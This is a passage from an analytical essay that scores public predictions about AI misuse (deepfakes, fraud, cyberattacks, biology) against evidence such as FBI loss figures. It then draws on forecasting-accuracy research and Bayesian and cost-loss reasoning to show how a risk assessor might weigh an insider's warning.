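A second objection is that researchers who look only at votes miss the harm deepfakes do to people even when no votes change. Stockwell told Parliament that people had made deepfake pornography of female British politicians, several of whom said they felt distressed and "sick". He worried that this could discourage women from standing for office.

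Deepfakes can also make people doubt genuine material. In *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, Walker (2026) reports that experts had this concern about the midterms. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that politicians can now dismiss embarrassing but genuine recordings as AI, and they set this aside as a separate problem from misinformation. The Turing Institute found that some British voters were unsure whether the material they saw was authentic. Fear of AI caused some of the damage. In 2024, people accused a real parliamentary candidate of being a fake because his profile picture looked artificial, and he received abuse online. Stockwell blames exaggerated warnings for helping such rumors spread, so false alarms about deepfakes can also do harm.

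Altman and Jourová warned about deepfakes persuading voters, so evidence of a different harm doesn't make their predictions correct. But it would also be wrong to conclude that deepfakes were harmless because they had little apparent effect on the 2024 elections.

### Altman's warning of a fraud crisis

On July 22, 2025, Altman told a conference at the Federal Reserve that he was "very nervous that we have an impending, significant fraud crisis". He expected criminals to use AI to get into people's accounts "very, very soon", according to Axios' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of AI "fraud crisis" targeting consumer accounts* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that he was terrified that some financial institutions still accepted a customer's voice as proof of identity, because AI can imitate voices. Altman also had a commercial interest in the subject, as he co-founded World, a project that identifies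 people by scanning their irises.

Nine days later, Haywood Talcove (2025) replied in *I'm a cybersecurity CEO who advises over 9,000 agencies* that the crisis had already arrived. He has an interest too, because his division of LexisNexis Risk Solutions works with government agencies to prevent fraud.

Talcove was right that such fraud wasn't new. In *Get Ready for Deepfakes to be Used in Financial Scams* (August 2020), Jon Bateman, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, pointed out that the famous election-eve deepfake was still hypothetical, while criminals had already used a cloned voice to take $243,000 from a British energy company. He had already described ten ways to use fake media for financial crime, nine of them hypothetical, and two of the nine happened within a few months. He also suggested that banks might need to rethink identifying customers by voice,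 five years before Altman did.

Individual cases don't make a crisis, though, so the best test is the total amount of money lost. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives the losses that victims of internet crime reported, about 85% of which came from fraud in 2025:

| Year | Reported losses | Increase on the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
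| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

Losses rose quickly in 2025, but more slowly than in 2024 and much more slowly than in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so there is no sign of a tipping point. But only five months of 2025 came after Altman's speech, which makes this an early test even for a prediction of "very, very soon". The FBI hasn't yet published its total for 2026, which would be about $27 billion if the trend since 2022 continued.

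For 2025, the FBI also counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. It recorded 22,364, with losses of $893 million, or 4.3% of all reported losses. About $632 million was lost to investment scams, in which criminals use AI to chat with thousands of victims or to fake celebrity endorsements. Businesses lost just over $30 million to AI-related scams involving fake emails or calls from bosses and suppliers, about 1% of all losses to that type of scam. Victims lost more than $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a caller may imitate the voice of a relative in trouble.

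These figures are probably too low, since people fooled by a good voice clone may never find out. The FBI makes this argument about investment scams, where AI-related losses are only a small part of more than $8 billion. But many of those scams involved no AI, so the gap between the two figures doesn't show how much AI fraud went unnoticed. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud much higher, at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). The group thinks total losses were about seven times what victims reported, and $6.3 billion is about seven times $893 million. It therefore seems to have assumed that people report AI-related fraud as often as any other kind, which nobody has established.

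The figures can also overstate the harm that AI adds, because some gangs may use it for scams they were already running. Many of the largest investment scams come from compounds in Southeast Asia, where gangs force trafficked people to write to victims, and chatbots could simply replace some of these workers.

The figures also don't measure the crime that terrified Altman, in which criminals pose as customers to fool the bank. The FBI reports $360 million in losses from criminals who posed as bank staff to take over customers' accounts. To support his prediction, the report on 2026 would have to show losses well above $27 billion and a much larger AI-related share. A larger share alone could just mean that more victims had learned to suspect AI.

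| Prediction | Deadline | Stage | Mark in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2019: people may misuse models like GPT-2 to fake news and impersonate others | None | Use | Right direction, no deadline to miss |
| Li, September 2019: the public can make "perfectly real" deepfakes | September 2020 | Access | Late by about five years |
| Altman, 2023: AI persuasion will be a powerful force in elections | None, but he mentioned 2024 | Harm | No clear evidence |
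| Altman, July 2025: a significant fraud crisis | "Very, very soon" | Harm | Right direction, no break in the trend by the end of 2025 |

### Why criminals found a use for deepfakes first

Criminals were making money from cloned voices by 2019, when the tools were still crude, but nobody has clearly shown that a deepfake changed an election. This is largely because a fraudster may need to fool only one person, far fewer than it usually takes to change an election.

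Fraud with a cloned voice can be profitable even if it fools very few people. If a gang calls 10,000 people and three of them each lose $20,699, the average loss in the FBI's 2025 figures, the gang makes about $62,000. It also learns immediately which script worked and can use it again the next day. A political operative who changes three votes with the same number of calls won't affect the result unless the election is almost tied, and he won't find out until polling day whether the calls were worth making.

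A political fake also has to spread, and the more people see it, the more likely a journalist or the candidate is to expose it. A fraudster has to fool only one person, and as Bateman pointed out, a deepfake sent directly to one person may be the hardest kind to stop. The fraudster can also choose a victim with no reason to be suspicious, such as a father who thinks his son has been arrested, but a political operative has to persuade the other side's supporters, who are the least likely to believe him.

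## Which features go with accurate predictions

A fraudster has to fool far fewer people than a propagandist, so anyone who noticed this in 2019 could have guessed that deepfakes would be used to steal money before they changed election results. Other features of a prediction, such as its deadline, the data behind it or the speaker's tone, might also help distinguish accurate warnings from inaccurate ones in advance. Researchers have tested some of these features on thousands of forecasts about technology and politics, so their results are a better starting point than the few predictions about AI misuse.

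### What worked in technology forecasting

Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) sorted forecasts by nine attributes in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*. Only two, method and time horizon, had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. Forecasts that used numerical methods did better than those based on judgment, and near-term forecasts did better than long-term ones. Forecasts about computers and robots were also more accurate than others, though the researchers couldn't tell why from the data.

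A forecast counted as a success if it missed the event's date by no more than 30% of the time between the forecast and the predicted date. Kott and Perconti report success rates of 38–39% for forecasts up to ten years ahead and 14% for longer ones. Forecasts for the next five years did no better than those for six to ten years ahead, perhaps because the scoring rule allowed them less error. An eight-year forecast could be off by more than two years and still succeed, but a one-year forecast had to be right to within four months.

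Kevin Mandia's prediction would have failed this test, because the attack he expected in a year came after about five months. It still counts as a correct warning because the attack came before his deadline, but a company that had planned to be ready in a year would have been too late.

Fye and colleagues also found that experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while numerical methods were best at predicting when. Hao Li's forecast of convincing deepfakes fits this pattern, since he was right that they were coming but wrong about the date by about five years. Forecasters in the study overestimated the wait as often as they underestimated it, so adding a year to every forecast would not have helped.

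In a larger study, the same team checked 1,055 forecasts but could not build a model that predicted which ones would succeed, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The features affect a forecast's odds of success, but much of the variation looked random or came from something the team hadn't recorded.

Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the same scoring rule to forecasts made at least ten years ahead. Forecasts that extended a numerical trend succeeded in 38 of 80 cases (48%), compared with 10 of 61 (16%) for forecasts obtained by asking experts. But 60 of the 61 expert forecasts came from a single 1964 report, so the 16% may reflect that report more than experts in general. For example, the report predicted that soldiers would have a light, rocket-type weapon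 by 1984, although the bazooka had existed since 1942. Success rates for trend forecasts also varied widely, from 68% in a NASA study to 20% in a United Nations study of agriculture.

Luke Muehlhauser commissioned that study for the funder Open Philanthropy and found it hard to learn from. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* (2019), he points out that studies of old forecasts can rarely show what made some of them more accurate, because nobody assigned the forecasting methods at random. For example, forecasters may extend trends mostly when a subject changes smoothly, and such subjects are easier to predict by any method.

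### Why famous experts did worse

In the best-known study of expert forecasters, Philip Tetlock collected 82,361 predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics, according to Begley's *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong*. A typical question was whether a country's growth over the next five years would speed up, slow down or stay about the same. Having a doctorate, policy experience or access to classified information made no difference to accuracy, but the experts whom the media liked most were the least accurate.

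Thinking style mattered too. Tetlock called experts who explain everything with one big idea "hedgehogs", and those who combine many small and sometimes conflicting ideas "foxes". Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that foxes were better calibrated and better at telling likely events from unlikely ones. Foxes also learned more from surprises, changing their minds by about 59% of the amount they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs, according to Collins in *Expert Political judgment*. If a surprise should have moved someone from 80% to 30%, a fox would have moved to about 50% and a hedgehog to about 70%.

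These tendencies have many exceptions. Tetlock (2006), in *Expert political judgment*, reports that balanced thinking has a correlation of 0.37 with less overconfidence and 0.28 with less publicity. Squaring these correlations shows that balanced thinking accounts for about 14% of the differences in overconfidence and 8% of those in publicity. Tetlock thinks the link between overconfidence and fame runs both ways, because journalists find overconfident experts more quotable and such experts may seek more attention.

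According to a summary by CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, he found that forecasters gave too much probability to change and too little to the status quo, and that specialists did this more than well-informed people from other fields. Specialists also overpredicted rare events by a larger margin. These findings apply directly to warnings that misuse is about to surge, because such warnings predict a change, and often a rare one.

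Specialist knowledge can still help. When the Long Now Foundation (2007) asked Tetlock who had been most accurate about the Iraq War, he named the regional experts. Luu's *Futurist predictions*, a blogger's review of well-known futurists, also found that the relatively accurate ones knew their subject deeply. Luu notes that the people Tetlock studied generally predicted outside their own fields, but thinks the accurate ones succeeded similarly, by digging deeply into the data. But expertise alone wasn't enough, since Collins reports that Tetlock's experts did no better in their own fields than outside them.

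### Insiders who forecast well

Some government analysts have a much better record than Tetlock's experts. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 Canadian intelligence analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The analysts gave each forecast a probability out of ten in the internal version of their report, and a manager reviewed it. For example, they gave a 1-in-10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months.

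The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas always forecasting the events' overall frequency would have scored 0.240. The forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best of Tetlock's experts.

The analysts were also too cautious. When Mandel and Barnes made the forecasts more extreme, for example by changing 75% to 90% and 90% to 100%, the typical gap between the stated chances and how often the events happened fell from about 13 percentage points to 5.

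*Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up covering 3,622 forecasts, found no support for the idea that the analysts were accurate mainly because their topics were easy. That explanation had seemed plausible because most countries don't start a war in any given six months. Mandel and Barnes suspect that accountability helped, because the analysts had to defend each forecast to managers and other skeptical readers. This is still a guess, since nobody has compared them with similar analysts who worked without review. The analysts also didn't receive regular scores at the time, so the study can't show how much scoring would have added.

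Training and teamwork may help as well. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) describes a tournament in which 743 people forecast 199 world events over two years. Forecasters did better if they were open-minded, had training in probability, or worked in teams that discussed their reasons. The same people tended to do well throughout, so a forecaster's record is useful evidence about their next forecast.

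AI executives answering questions on stage usually make predictions without such a review and without giving a numerical probability. Among the insiders who have warned about AI misuse, Britain's NCSC most resembles the Canadian analysts, because its written assessments use a fixed scale of probabilities.

### Ten predictions about AI misuse

The table compares ten of the predictions about biology, cyberattacks, deepfakes and fraud. A "measured trend" means that there was public data anyone could have extrapolated. "Control" means how much the speaker's own organization could do to cause or prevent the outcome.

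| Prediction | Stage | Exact deadline | Measured trend | Speaker's control | Others who must act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, 2023: models may supply the missing knowledge for biological weapons | Capability | Yes | No | Some | None | Hit on written tests |
| OpenAI, 2025: coming models reach "High" in biology | Capability | No | Yes | High | None | Hit, by its own judgment |
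| Li, 2019: the public can make "perfectly real" deepfakes | Access | Yes | No | Some | A few app makers | Late |
| Stamos, 2026: open-weight models catch up at finding bugs | Access | Yes | Partly | None | A few AI companies | Unresolved |
| Mandia, 2025: an attack using AI agents | Use | Yes | No | None | One group of attackers | Hit |
| NCSC, 2025: AI helps a wider range of attackers | Use | Yes | No | None | Many attackers | Hit |
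| Open letter, 2026: attacks far more widespread | Use | No | No | Some | Many attackers | Unresolved |
| NCSC, 2024: AI increases the volume and impact of attacks | Use and harm | Yes | Partly | None | Many attackers | Unresolved |
| Altman, 2023: AI persuasion is a powerful force in elections | Harm | No | No | Some | Many campaigners and voters | Miss, if due in 2024 |
| Altman, 2025: a fraud crisis | Harm | No | Yes | Some | Many criminals and victims | Unresolved |

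### Stage and specificity

Predictions about later stages of misuse should fail more often, because harm requires capability, access and use to come first. If each of these four stages had an 80% chance once the previous one had happened, the capability would be 80% likely but the harm only 41%. Wise found this pattern in American predictions from 1890 to 1940. The table also fits it, since both capability predictions are hits and neither of the predictions purely about harm is.

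The pattern has exceptions. Mandia and the NCSC were right about use, and all 15 of the forecasts that human-level AI would arrive by some date before 2012 were wrong about capability.

A specific prediction should be more trustworthy because the speaker has accepted that others can tell if it fails. But specific details make a prediction less likely to come true, since there are more ways to be wrong. Muehlhauser quotes a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. This was precise enough to check, and the actual figure was about 369. He also quotes a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, which is too vague to prove wrong.

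We can't tell from these studies whether specific forecasts are more accurate than vague ones, because researchers have to discard the vague ones before scoring. Even among forecasts with a number attached, Mandel and Barnes found no clear outcome for about 20%.

In the table, three of the six predictions with a deadline are hits, compared with one of the four without, but that difference is too small to mean much. The unresolved cases are more informative. Alex Stamos and the NCSC's 2024 assessment both gave deadlines, but their predictions remain unresolved because Stamos didn't define "catch up" and the NCSC's public figures don't show which attacks used AI. OpenAI's biology prediction had no deadline and still came true within a month, by OpenAI's own judgment.

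### Trends, control and private data

The general studies give the most support to predictions based on measured trends. Someone who cites a measured trend has to say what is growing and how fast, and the trend already reflects many obstacles that a story about the future might leave out.

Fraud is the best example among the misuse cases. Extending the 2022 to 2024 growth in losses reported to the FBI by one year would have given a forecast of $21.1 billion for 2025, close to the actual $20.9 billion. This forecast needed two numbers from a public report and would have been more useful than Altman's warning of a crisis "very, very soon".

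Overall, though, the predictions in the table with a trend behind them seem to have been less accurate. Only one of the four with a full or partial trend was a hit, compared with three of the six without one. This may be because two of those three hits concerned something too new to have a trend, such as the first attack run by AI agents.

Predictions based on past trends can also be wrong in either direction. Forecasters overestimated the 2025 score on SWE-bench Verified, the test of software repairs. According to Epoch AI, some of them had reasoned that scores usually climb quickly once they start rising. By contrast, spending on AI-generated political ads rose so much between 2024 and 2026 that no sensible extension of the earlier figures would have predicted it.

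The table shows no advantage for speakers with some control over the outcome. Two of their six predictions are hits, compared with two of the four by speakers with no control. Dario Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code within six months missed its deadline even at his own company. Control should help because people know their own plans, which is why company managers forecast earnings better than outside analysts when the result depends on the managers' decisions.

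This may be because control over a model gives little control over what strangers do with it. The number of other people who must act separates the hits from the other predictions much better. Three predictions needed action from nobody outside the AI companies, or from just one group of attackers, and all three were hits. Of the other seven, only the NCSC's forecast that AI would help a wider range of attackers was a hit. It needed many people to act, but they were already breaking into networks and only had to adopt a new tool.

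The evidence on whether private data improves predictions is mixed. Access to classified information didn't help Tetlock's experts, but the Canadian analysts, whose job was to read and write intelligence, did very well. The difference could come from the review process, the questions or the people. Access to secret information is therefore a poor reason on its own to trust a speaker's predicted date, but it is more persuasive if colleagues with the same access have checked the forecast.

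### The attacker's gain

Criminals and spies are more likely to adopt a technique if they benefit from it, so predictions of misuse that benefits them should come true sooner. None of these studies tested this, because they covered technology and politics rather than crime, but the cases offer some support. The attackers in the two successful predictions about use already wanted to break into networks, and AI did some of the work for them. A political operative gains less from a deepfake, because most voters won't change their minds.

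AI misuse can be very profitable without surging, as fraud shows. Voice cloning can make money, but total fraud losses have not jumped above their trend. Many gangs were already making plenty from ordinary messages and phone calls, so what matters is how much more they earn with AI. If each gang steals $1 million a year without AI and $1.1 million with it, fraud will rise by only 10% even if every gang switches.

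A small gain can also be enough to cause a surge when the cost is low. In 2026, American campaigns bought huge numbers of AI-generated ads without clear evidence that the ads won votes. Someone who looked only at the proven gain would not have predicted that surge.

### Moved deadlines and confident wording

A forecaster who keeps postponing the predicted date of the same event, as Elon Musk has with driverless cars, may be choosing dates to fit a belief that it must be close. But changing a date can also be a good sign. The forecasters Tetlock called foxes were more accurate partly because they changed their minds when events surprised them. It helps to check whether the speaker admits the earlier error and explains what new evidence caused the change.

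Li's is the only prediction in the table with a clear history of revision. He moved his deadline closer without much new evidence, which made his forecast less accurate.

If Benjamin Todd is right that AI leaders' promises tend to come true up to a year late, a listener can still learn from them by allowing for the delay. This works only for predictions that eventually come true.

Confident wording is an unreliable sign of accuracy because public attention rewards it whether or not people know a lot. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that an expert who wants a lot of media attention shouldn't be diffident. The most strongly worded predictions in the table have done poorly. Li's "perfectly real" deepfakes came late, and Altman's fraud crisis and the NCSC's "almost certain" forecast about the volume and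 impact of attacks are both unresolved. Amodei's written warning of "a substantial risk", with a condition about safeguards, has done better, though such cautious wording is also harder to prove wrong.

The Canadian analysts are the counterexample. Events they called almost certain nearly always happened, and they should have been more confident in their predictions than they were. Confidence from someone with a scored record like theirs deserves to be believed, but very few people who warn about AI misuse have such a record.

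### How much ten cases can show

The number of other people who must act looks like the best guide to accuracy in the table, but the pattern could be luck. All three predictions that needed few or no other people were hits. If the four hits were scattered at random among the ten predictions, the chance of this would be 1 in 30. With seven unrelated features, the chance that at least one would look this good is about 1 in 5. The feature also overlaps with stage, because predictions about capability rarely need outsiders to act, and ten cases are too few to separate the two.

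The cases aren't independent or typical. OpenAI or its chief executive made three of the predictions, the company signed a fourth, and the NCSC made two more. Most are well known because a prominent person said something striking, and Tetlock's results suggest that such people forecast worse than their less prominent colleagues. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* adds that public predictions about AI probably lean towards short timescales, partly because those are the ones people record. The hit rate of 4 in 10 is therefore a poor estimate of how often ordinary AI company staff would be right.

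The results also depend on judgment, as an example from State of AI Report's *Predictions* shows. In 2023, its investors predicted that someone would spend more than $1 billion on training a single model within a year. They graded this a miss in 2024, but it has since come true. They defend the strict deadline on the grounds that a prediction only counts as a forecast if it can fail by a set date.

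Li's prediction shows how much one such choice matters. With his forecast marked "late", the predicted event has eventually happened in five of the six settled cases, and the only exception is about harm. This suggests that insiders are right about everything short of harm if we wait long enough. But Li also said that even the best possible algorithm couldn't recognize a perfect deepfake, and forensic software apparently still can. If we count that claim, "late" becomes "miss", the total falls to four out of six, and there is also an exception at the access stage.

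The result for Altman's warning about elections depends just as much on how we score it. It is a miss only if we treat his mention of the 2024 election as a deadline and the lack of clear evidence as a failure. If we call it unresolved, the table contains no settled prediction of harm, so the evidence for distrusting such predictions has to come from Wise's study and the earlier warnings about weapons of mass destruction.

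## How much weight to give an insider's warning

Ten predictions are too few to show how often insiders are right, but a risk assessor who hears a warning still has to decide how to respond. Simple arithmetic can help, mainly by showing which of her guesses affect that decision.

### From a warning to a probability

Suppose that in December 2026, an executive at an AI security company warns a hospital group that criminals using AI will shut down its computers within a year. This case and its numbers are invented.

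The group's risk assessor first writes down the stage the warning is about, which is harm, and its deadline, which is the end of 2027. She defines the event as a cyberattack that stops the group's computers for at least a day. She leaves AI out of the definition because an attack is just as bad for patients if a person wrote the malicious code, and because investigators might never find out whether AI wrote it.

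Next, she needs a base rate. Last year, 4 of 40 similar hospital groups suffered a shutdown like this, so she starts at 10%. She should choose the comparison group before she considers how convincing the executive sounded, because a different group could give a very different figure.

She then estimates the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the warning is if a shutdown is coming than if it isn't. If warnings like this one came before 60% of past shutdowns and 20% of quiet years, the ratio is 60/20, or 3. She combines it with the base rate using a form of Bayes' theorem:

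Odds after the warning = odds before the warning × likelihood ratio

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 3 gives 3 to 9, or 1 to 3, which is a probability of 25%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Of 1,000 hospital groups, 100 will have a shutdown this year, and 60 of those will have had a warning. Of the 900 without a shutdown, 180 will also have had a warning. So 240 groups will have had a warning, and 60 of them, or 25%, will have a shutdown.

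The table shows the result for other base rates and ratios:

| Base rate | Ratio of 1.2 | Ratio of 3 | Ratio of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 11% | 29% |
| 10% | 12% | 25% | 53% |
| 40% | 44% | 67% | 87% |

The first row applies to a warning that terrorists will kill 100 people with a biological weapon within two years. Judging from history, the base rate for such an attack is about 4%. Even after a very informative warning, the attack would be less likely than not.

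### Why the likelihood ratio is hard to know

The assessor can estimate the 60% by checking whether anyone had predicted each past shutdown. This is easy because, after an attack, journalists look for someone who predicted it.

The 20% is much harder to estimate. She would need a list of quiet years and a record of whether anyone gave a warning before each one. But nobody writes articles about hospitals that received no warning and had no incident, and nobody keeps a record of the security chiefs who privately told their boards not to worry.

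Her answer depends heavily on the share of quiet years that warnings preceded. If warnings came before 50% of quiet years, the ratio would be 1.2, and she should raise her estimate from 10% to 12%. If they came before 6%, the ratio would be 10, and she should raise it to 53%.

For AI-enabled cyberattacks in general, the chance of hearing a warning when no surge is coming is probably close to 100%. In 2026, prominent insiders warned about them in April, June, July, August, October and November, so almost any attack or quiet month this year would have followed a warning. Another warning is therefore almost no evidence of a surge. A change in one person's view is more informative, for example when an executive who has always said "three years" starts saying "one".

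An insider's silence is also evidence about the risk. In the example, the executive stays silent before 40% of shutdowns and 80% of quiet years, a ratio of 0.5, so silence should lower the assessor's estimate from 10% to about 5%. If the assessor raises her estimate after each warning but never lowers it when there is none, it will drift upwards whatever the real risk is.

A forecaster's scored record can justify a high ratio. The Canadian intelligence analysts Mandel and Barnes studied were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. If they were equally good at predicting events and non-events, a forecast above 50% from them had a ratio of 94/6, or about 16. Hardly anyone who warns about AI misuse has such a record, so a ratio between 1 and 3 seems reasonable for most public warnings. Features that go with accurate predictions, such as depending on few other people's actions, can help readers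 place a warning within that range.

The ratio should also be lower if the base rate already includes the executive's evidence. An executive who predicts more fraud because he has read the FBI's annual report tells the assessor nothing new if she used the same report to set her base rate.

### When several insiders agree

Suppose an executive at a second company gives the hospitals the same warning. If she used separate evidence and her warnings also have a ratio of 3, the assessor multiplies the odds by 3 again, which raises them from 1:3 to 1:1, or 50%. If she is only repeating what she heard from the first executive, the estimate should stay at 25%.

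Most cases fall between these two. Perhaps the second executive has some data of her own but was also influenced by the first warning, so she would repeat it 80% of the time if a shutdown was coming and 60% of the time if it wasn't. Her warning then has a ratio of only 80/60, or about 1.33, and raises the estimate from 25% to 31%.

The open letter about cyberattacks in August 2026 had more than 100 signatories. If each signature were independent evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, the assessor would have to multiply her odds by 3 a hundred times. That would multiply them by a 48-digit number, which is more confidence than any letter could justify.

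Clemen and Winkler (1985) showed in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of each extra source can fall very rapidly. In the simplest case, where all the sources are equally accurate and the errors of any two have the same correlation r, the equivalent number is:

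Independent sources = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

With a correlation of 0.5, 100 sources are worth 1.98 independent opinions. Adding more signatures would hardly help, because the total can never exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation, and here that limit is 2. Even if the correlation were only 0.2, the 100 signatures would be worth fewer than five independent opinions. Nobody has measured the correlation for AI companies, but it is probably high for organizations that sign the same text.

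People often overlook whether sources are independent when they judge a claim. *The Illusion of Consensus* describes four experiments in which participants were as confident in a conclusion from a single primary source as in one from several independent sources, even right after saying that independent sources were more believable. In a later study, *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, which used a mock social media feed, people did give independent sources more weight once they had seen many claims. But an assessor usually hears only a few warnings, so she should ask each speaker where the information came from.

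### Adding forecasters and trends

The assessor can also ask people who don't work in AI. Suppose a panel of forecasters puts the chance of a shutdown at 12%, and extending the recent trend in hospital attacks gives 15%. The median of those two figures and her own estimate of 25% is 15%.

In the 2022 tournament covered by *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, pooled forecasts were much better than individual ones but no better than extending the trend. The assessor should therefore go far above 15% only if she can name something the executive knows that the trend doesn't yet reflect.

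Two warnings that would each justify a 25% forecast on their own can together justify 50%, while the median of two 25% forecasts is 25%. Multiplying is right when each person has separate evidence, because neither has taken the other's into account. If people have mostly seen the same evidence and differ in how they judge it, a median or an average is right. Real panels are usually somewhere in between, so their pooled forecast tends to be a little too cautious.

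The assessor also has to avoid counting the warning twice. If the panel had heard it before settling on 12%, she shouldn't multiply the panel's odds by 3.

### Converting deadlines

Warnings and base rates often cover different periods. If an insider gives a 50% chance of a shutdown within two years, the chance for one year isn't 25%. To get through two years without a shutdown, the hospitals have to get through each of them, and if both are equally dangerous, the chance of getting through one year is the square root of 0.5, or 71%. That leaves a 29% chance of a shutdown each year. In general:

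Yearly chance = 1 − (1 − chance over the whole period)^(1 / number of years)

Conversely, a yearly base rate of 10% becomes about 15% over 18 months, the period in Demis Hassabis's warning about open-source models.

The formula assumes a constant risk, but people who warn about AI usually think the risk is growing. If the second year is twice as dangerous as the first, a 50% chance over two years means 19% in the first year and 38% in the second. Someone who holds that view should expect a quiet first year, and shouldn't abandon the view just because the first year is quiet.

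### When the deadline passes quietly

Suppose the end of 2027 comes and the hospitals have had no shutdown. How much should the assessor lower her estimate for 2028?

This depends on what she thought the warning meant. She might have given a 30% chance that the executive was right about a new wave of attacks, which would make a shutdown 60% likely each year, and a 70% chance that nothing had changed, which would make it 10% likely. Her overall estimate would then be 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%.

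The chance of a quiet year is 40% if there is a new wave and 90% if there isn't. After one quiet year, the chance that the executive was right about the wave falls from 30% to 16%, and the estimate for the next year falls to 18%. Two more quiet years lower the estimate to 14% and then 12%. The assessor shouldn't go straight back to 10% after a single quiet year, because one was fairly likely even if the executive was right.

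A bolder warning should lose credibility faster. If the executive had meant that a shutdown was 95% likely in a new wave, and the assessor had still arrived at 25% overall, one quiet year would lower her estimate to 11%.

The calculation also assumes that she would know if the event had happened. A hospital can't miss a day without computers, but it may never notice that a spy has copied its records. If she were predicting secret thefts and expected to discover half of them, a year without a discovery would lower the same 25% to only 22%.

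If the executive gives another one-year warning after the quiet year, that warning deserves a lower ratio than the first, because one more of his warnings has now been followed by a quiet year.

### Deciding what to do

A probability alone can't tell the hospitals whether to buy better protection. They also need to know what the protection costs and how much loss it would prevent. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists have used for decades, is to act when

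probability > cost of acting / avoidable loss

Acting costs a fixed amount, C, while doing nothing costs p × L on average, where p is the probability that the event happens and L is the avoidable loss. Acting is therefore cheaper on average when C is less than p × L.

*The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) applies this rule to Aesop's fable. It assumes that each alarm costs the village an hour's work by six people at $10 an hour, and that a wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each. The threshold is $60/$600, or 10%, so the boy should call for help even if he thinks the chance of a wolf is only 10%. As many as 90% of his alarms could then be false without him doing anything wrong.

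The hospitals are considering three precautions. Each one, taken on its own, would save them £1 million if a shutdown happened. The last column shows the lowest likelihood ratio at which a warning would justify the purchase:

| Precaution | Cost | Threshold | At 10%, before the warning | At 25%, after the warning | Ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline backups | £50,000 | 5% | Buy | Buy | None |
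| Night-time monitoring | £150,000 | 15% | Don't buy | Buy | 1.6 |
| Duplicate computer system | £400,000 | 40% | Don't buy | Don't buy | 6 |

The hospitals should already have bought the backups, with or without the warning. The warning makes monitoring worthwhile because it raises the estimate from below 15% to above it. The duplicate system is too expensive even with the warning.

The last column is useful because the assessor doesn't know the true ratio. She only has to believe it is above 1.6 to justify the monitoring. If a colleague thinks it is 5, they can disagree about how much weight to give the executive's warning and still agree to buy the monitoring.

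Volcano researchers have tested the rule on real events. In *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts*, Ardid, Dempsey and colleagues (2026) calculated what would have happened if authorities had acted on a computer model's forecasts. At Ontake in Japan, where an eruption killed 63 people in 2014, they estimate that closing the trails would have cut losses by about 90%, despite 40 false alarms. At Whakaari in New Zealand, where 22 people died in 2019, the estimated reduction is 36%. Both estimates were made after the fact and assume that people would have kept obeying the closures, and the Ontake figure rests on a single eruption.

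The rule works only if the probabilities are roughly right. Under one set of assumptions for Whakaari, a false alarm cost $0.5 million and a missed eruption cost $4 million on average, which implies acting when the probability of an eruption is above about 12.5%. But the forecasts were most valuable when authorities acted only if the model's probability was above 85–90%. The model's probabilities were probably much too high, so anyone who took them literally would have closed the island too often. An assessor should likewise correct an overconfident insider's probabilities before comparing them with a threshold.

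People who agree on the probability can still make different choices. Sarma and colleagues point out that a government official and a venture capitalist who accept the same forecast may weigh security against innovation differently. If one shutdown would bankrupt a small clinic, the clinic might also reasonably pay more for protection than the rule suggests, because the rule is based only on average costs.

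### The cost of repeated false alarms

The rule accounts for the immediate harm from each false alarm, but false alarms may also make people ignore the next warning. Researchers call this the cry-wolf effect and have studied it most closely in weather warnings.

About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they had done after recent warnings. People in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken shelter or other precautions. But most people didn't realize how common false alarms were. On a scale from 1 ("never") to 10 ("very frequent"), 65% rated their frequency 1 or 2.

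Other studies of tornadoes disagree. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where false alarms were more common, even after allowing for how strong the tornadoes were and how much warning people had, according to Lim, Liu and Egnoto in *Cry Wolf Effect*. But in their own four surveys of about 4,160 people in the southeastern United States, a county's actual false alarm rate didn't predict whether people took protective action. Counties differ in many other ways, which may explain some of the disagreement.

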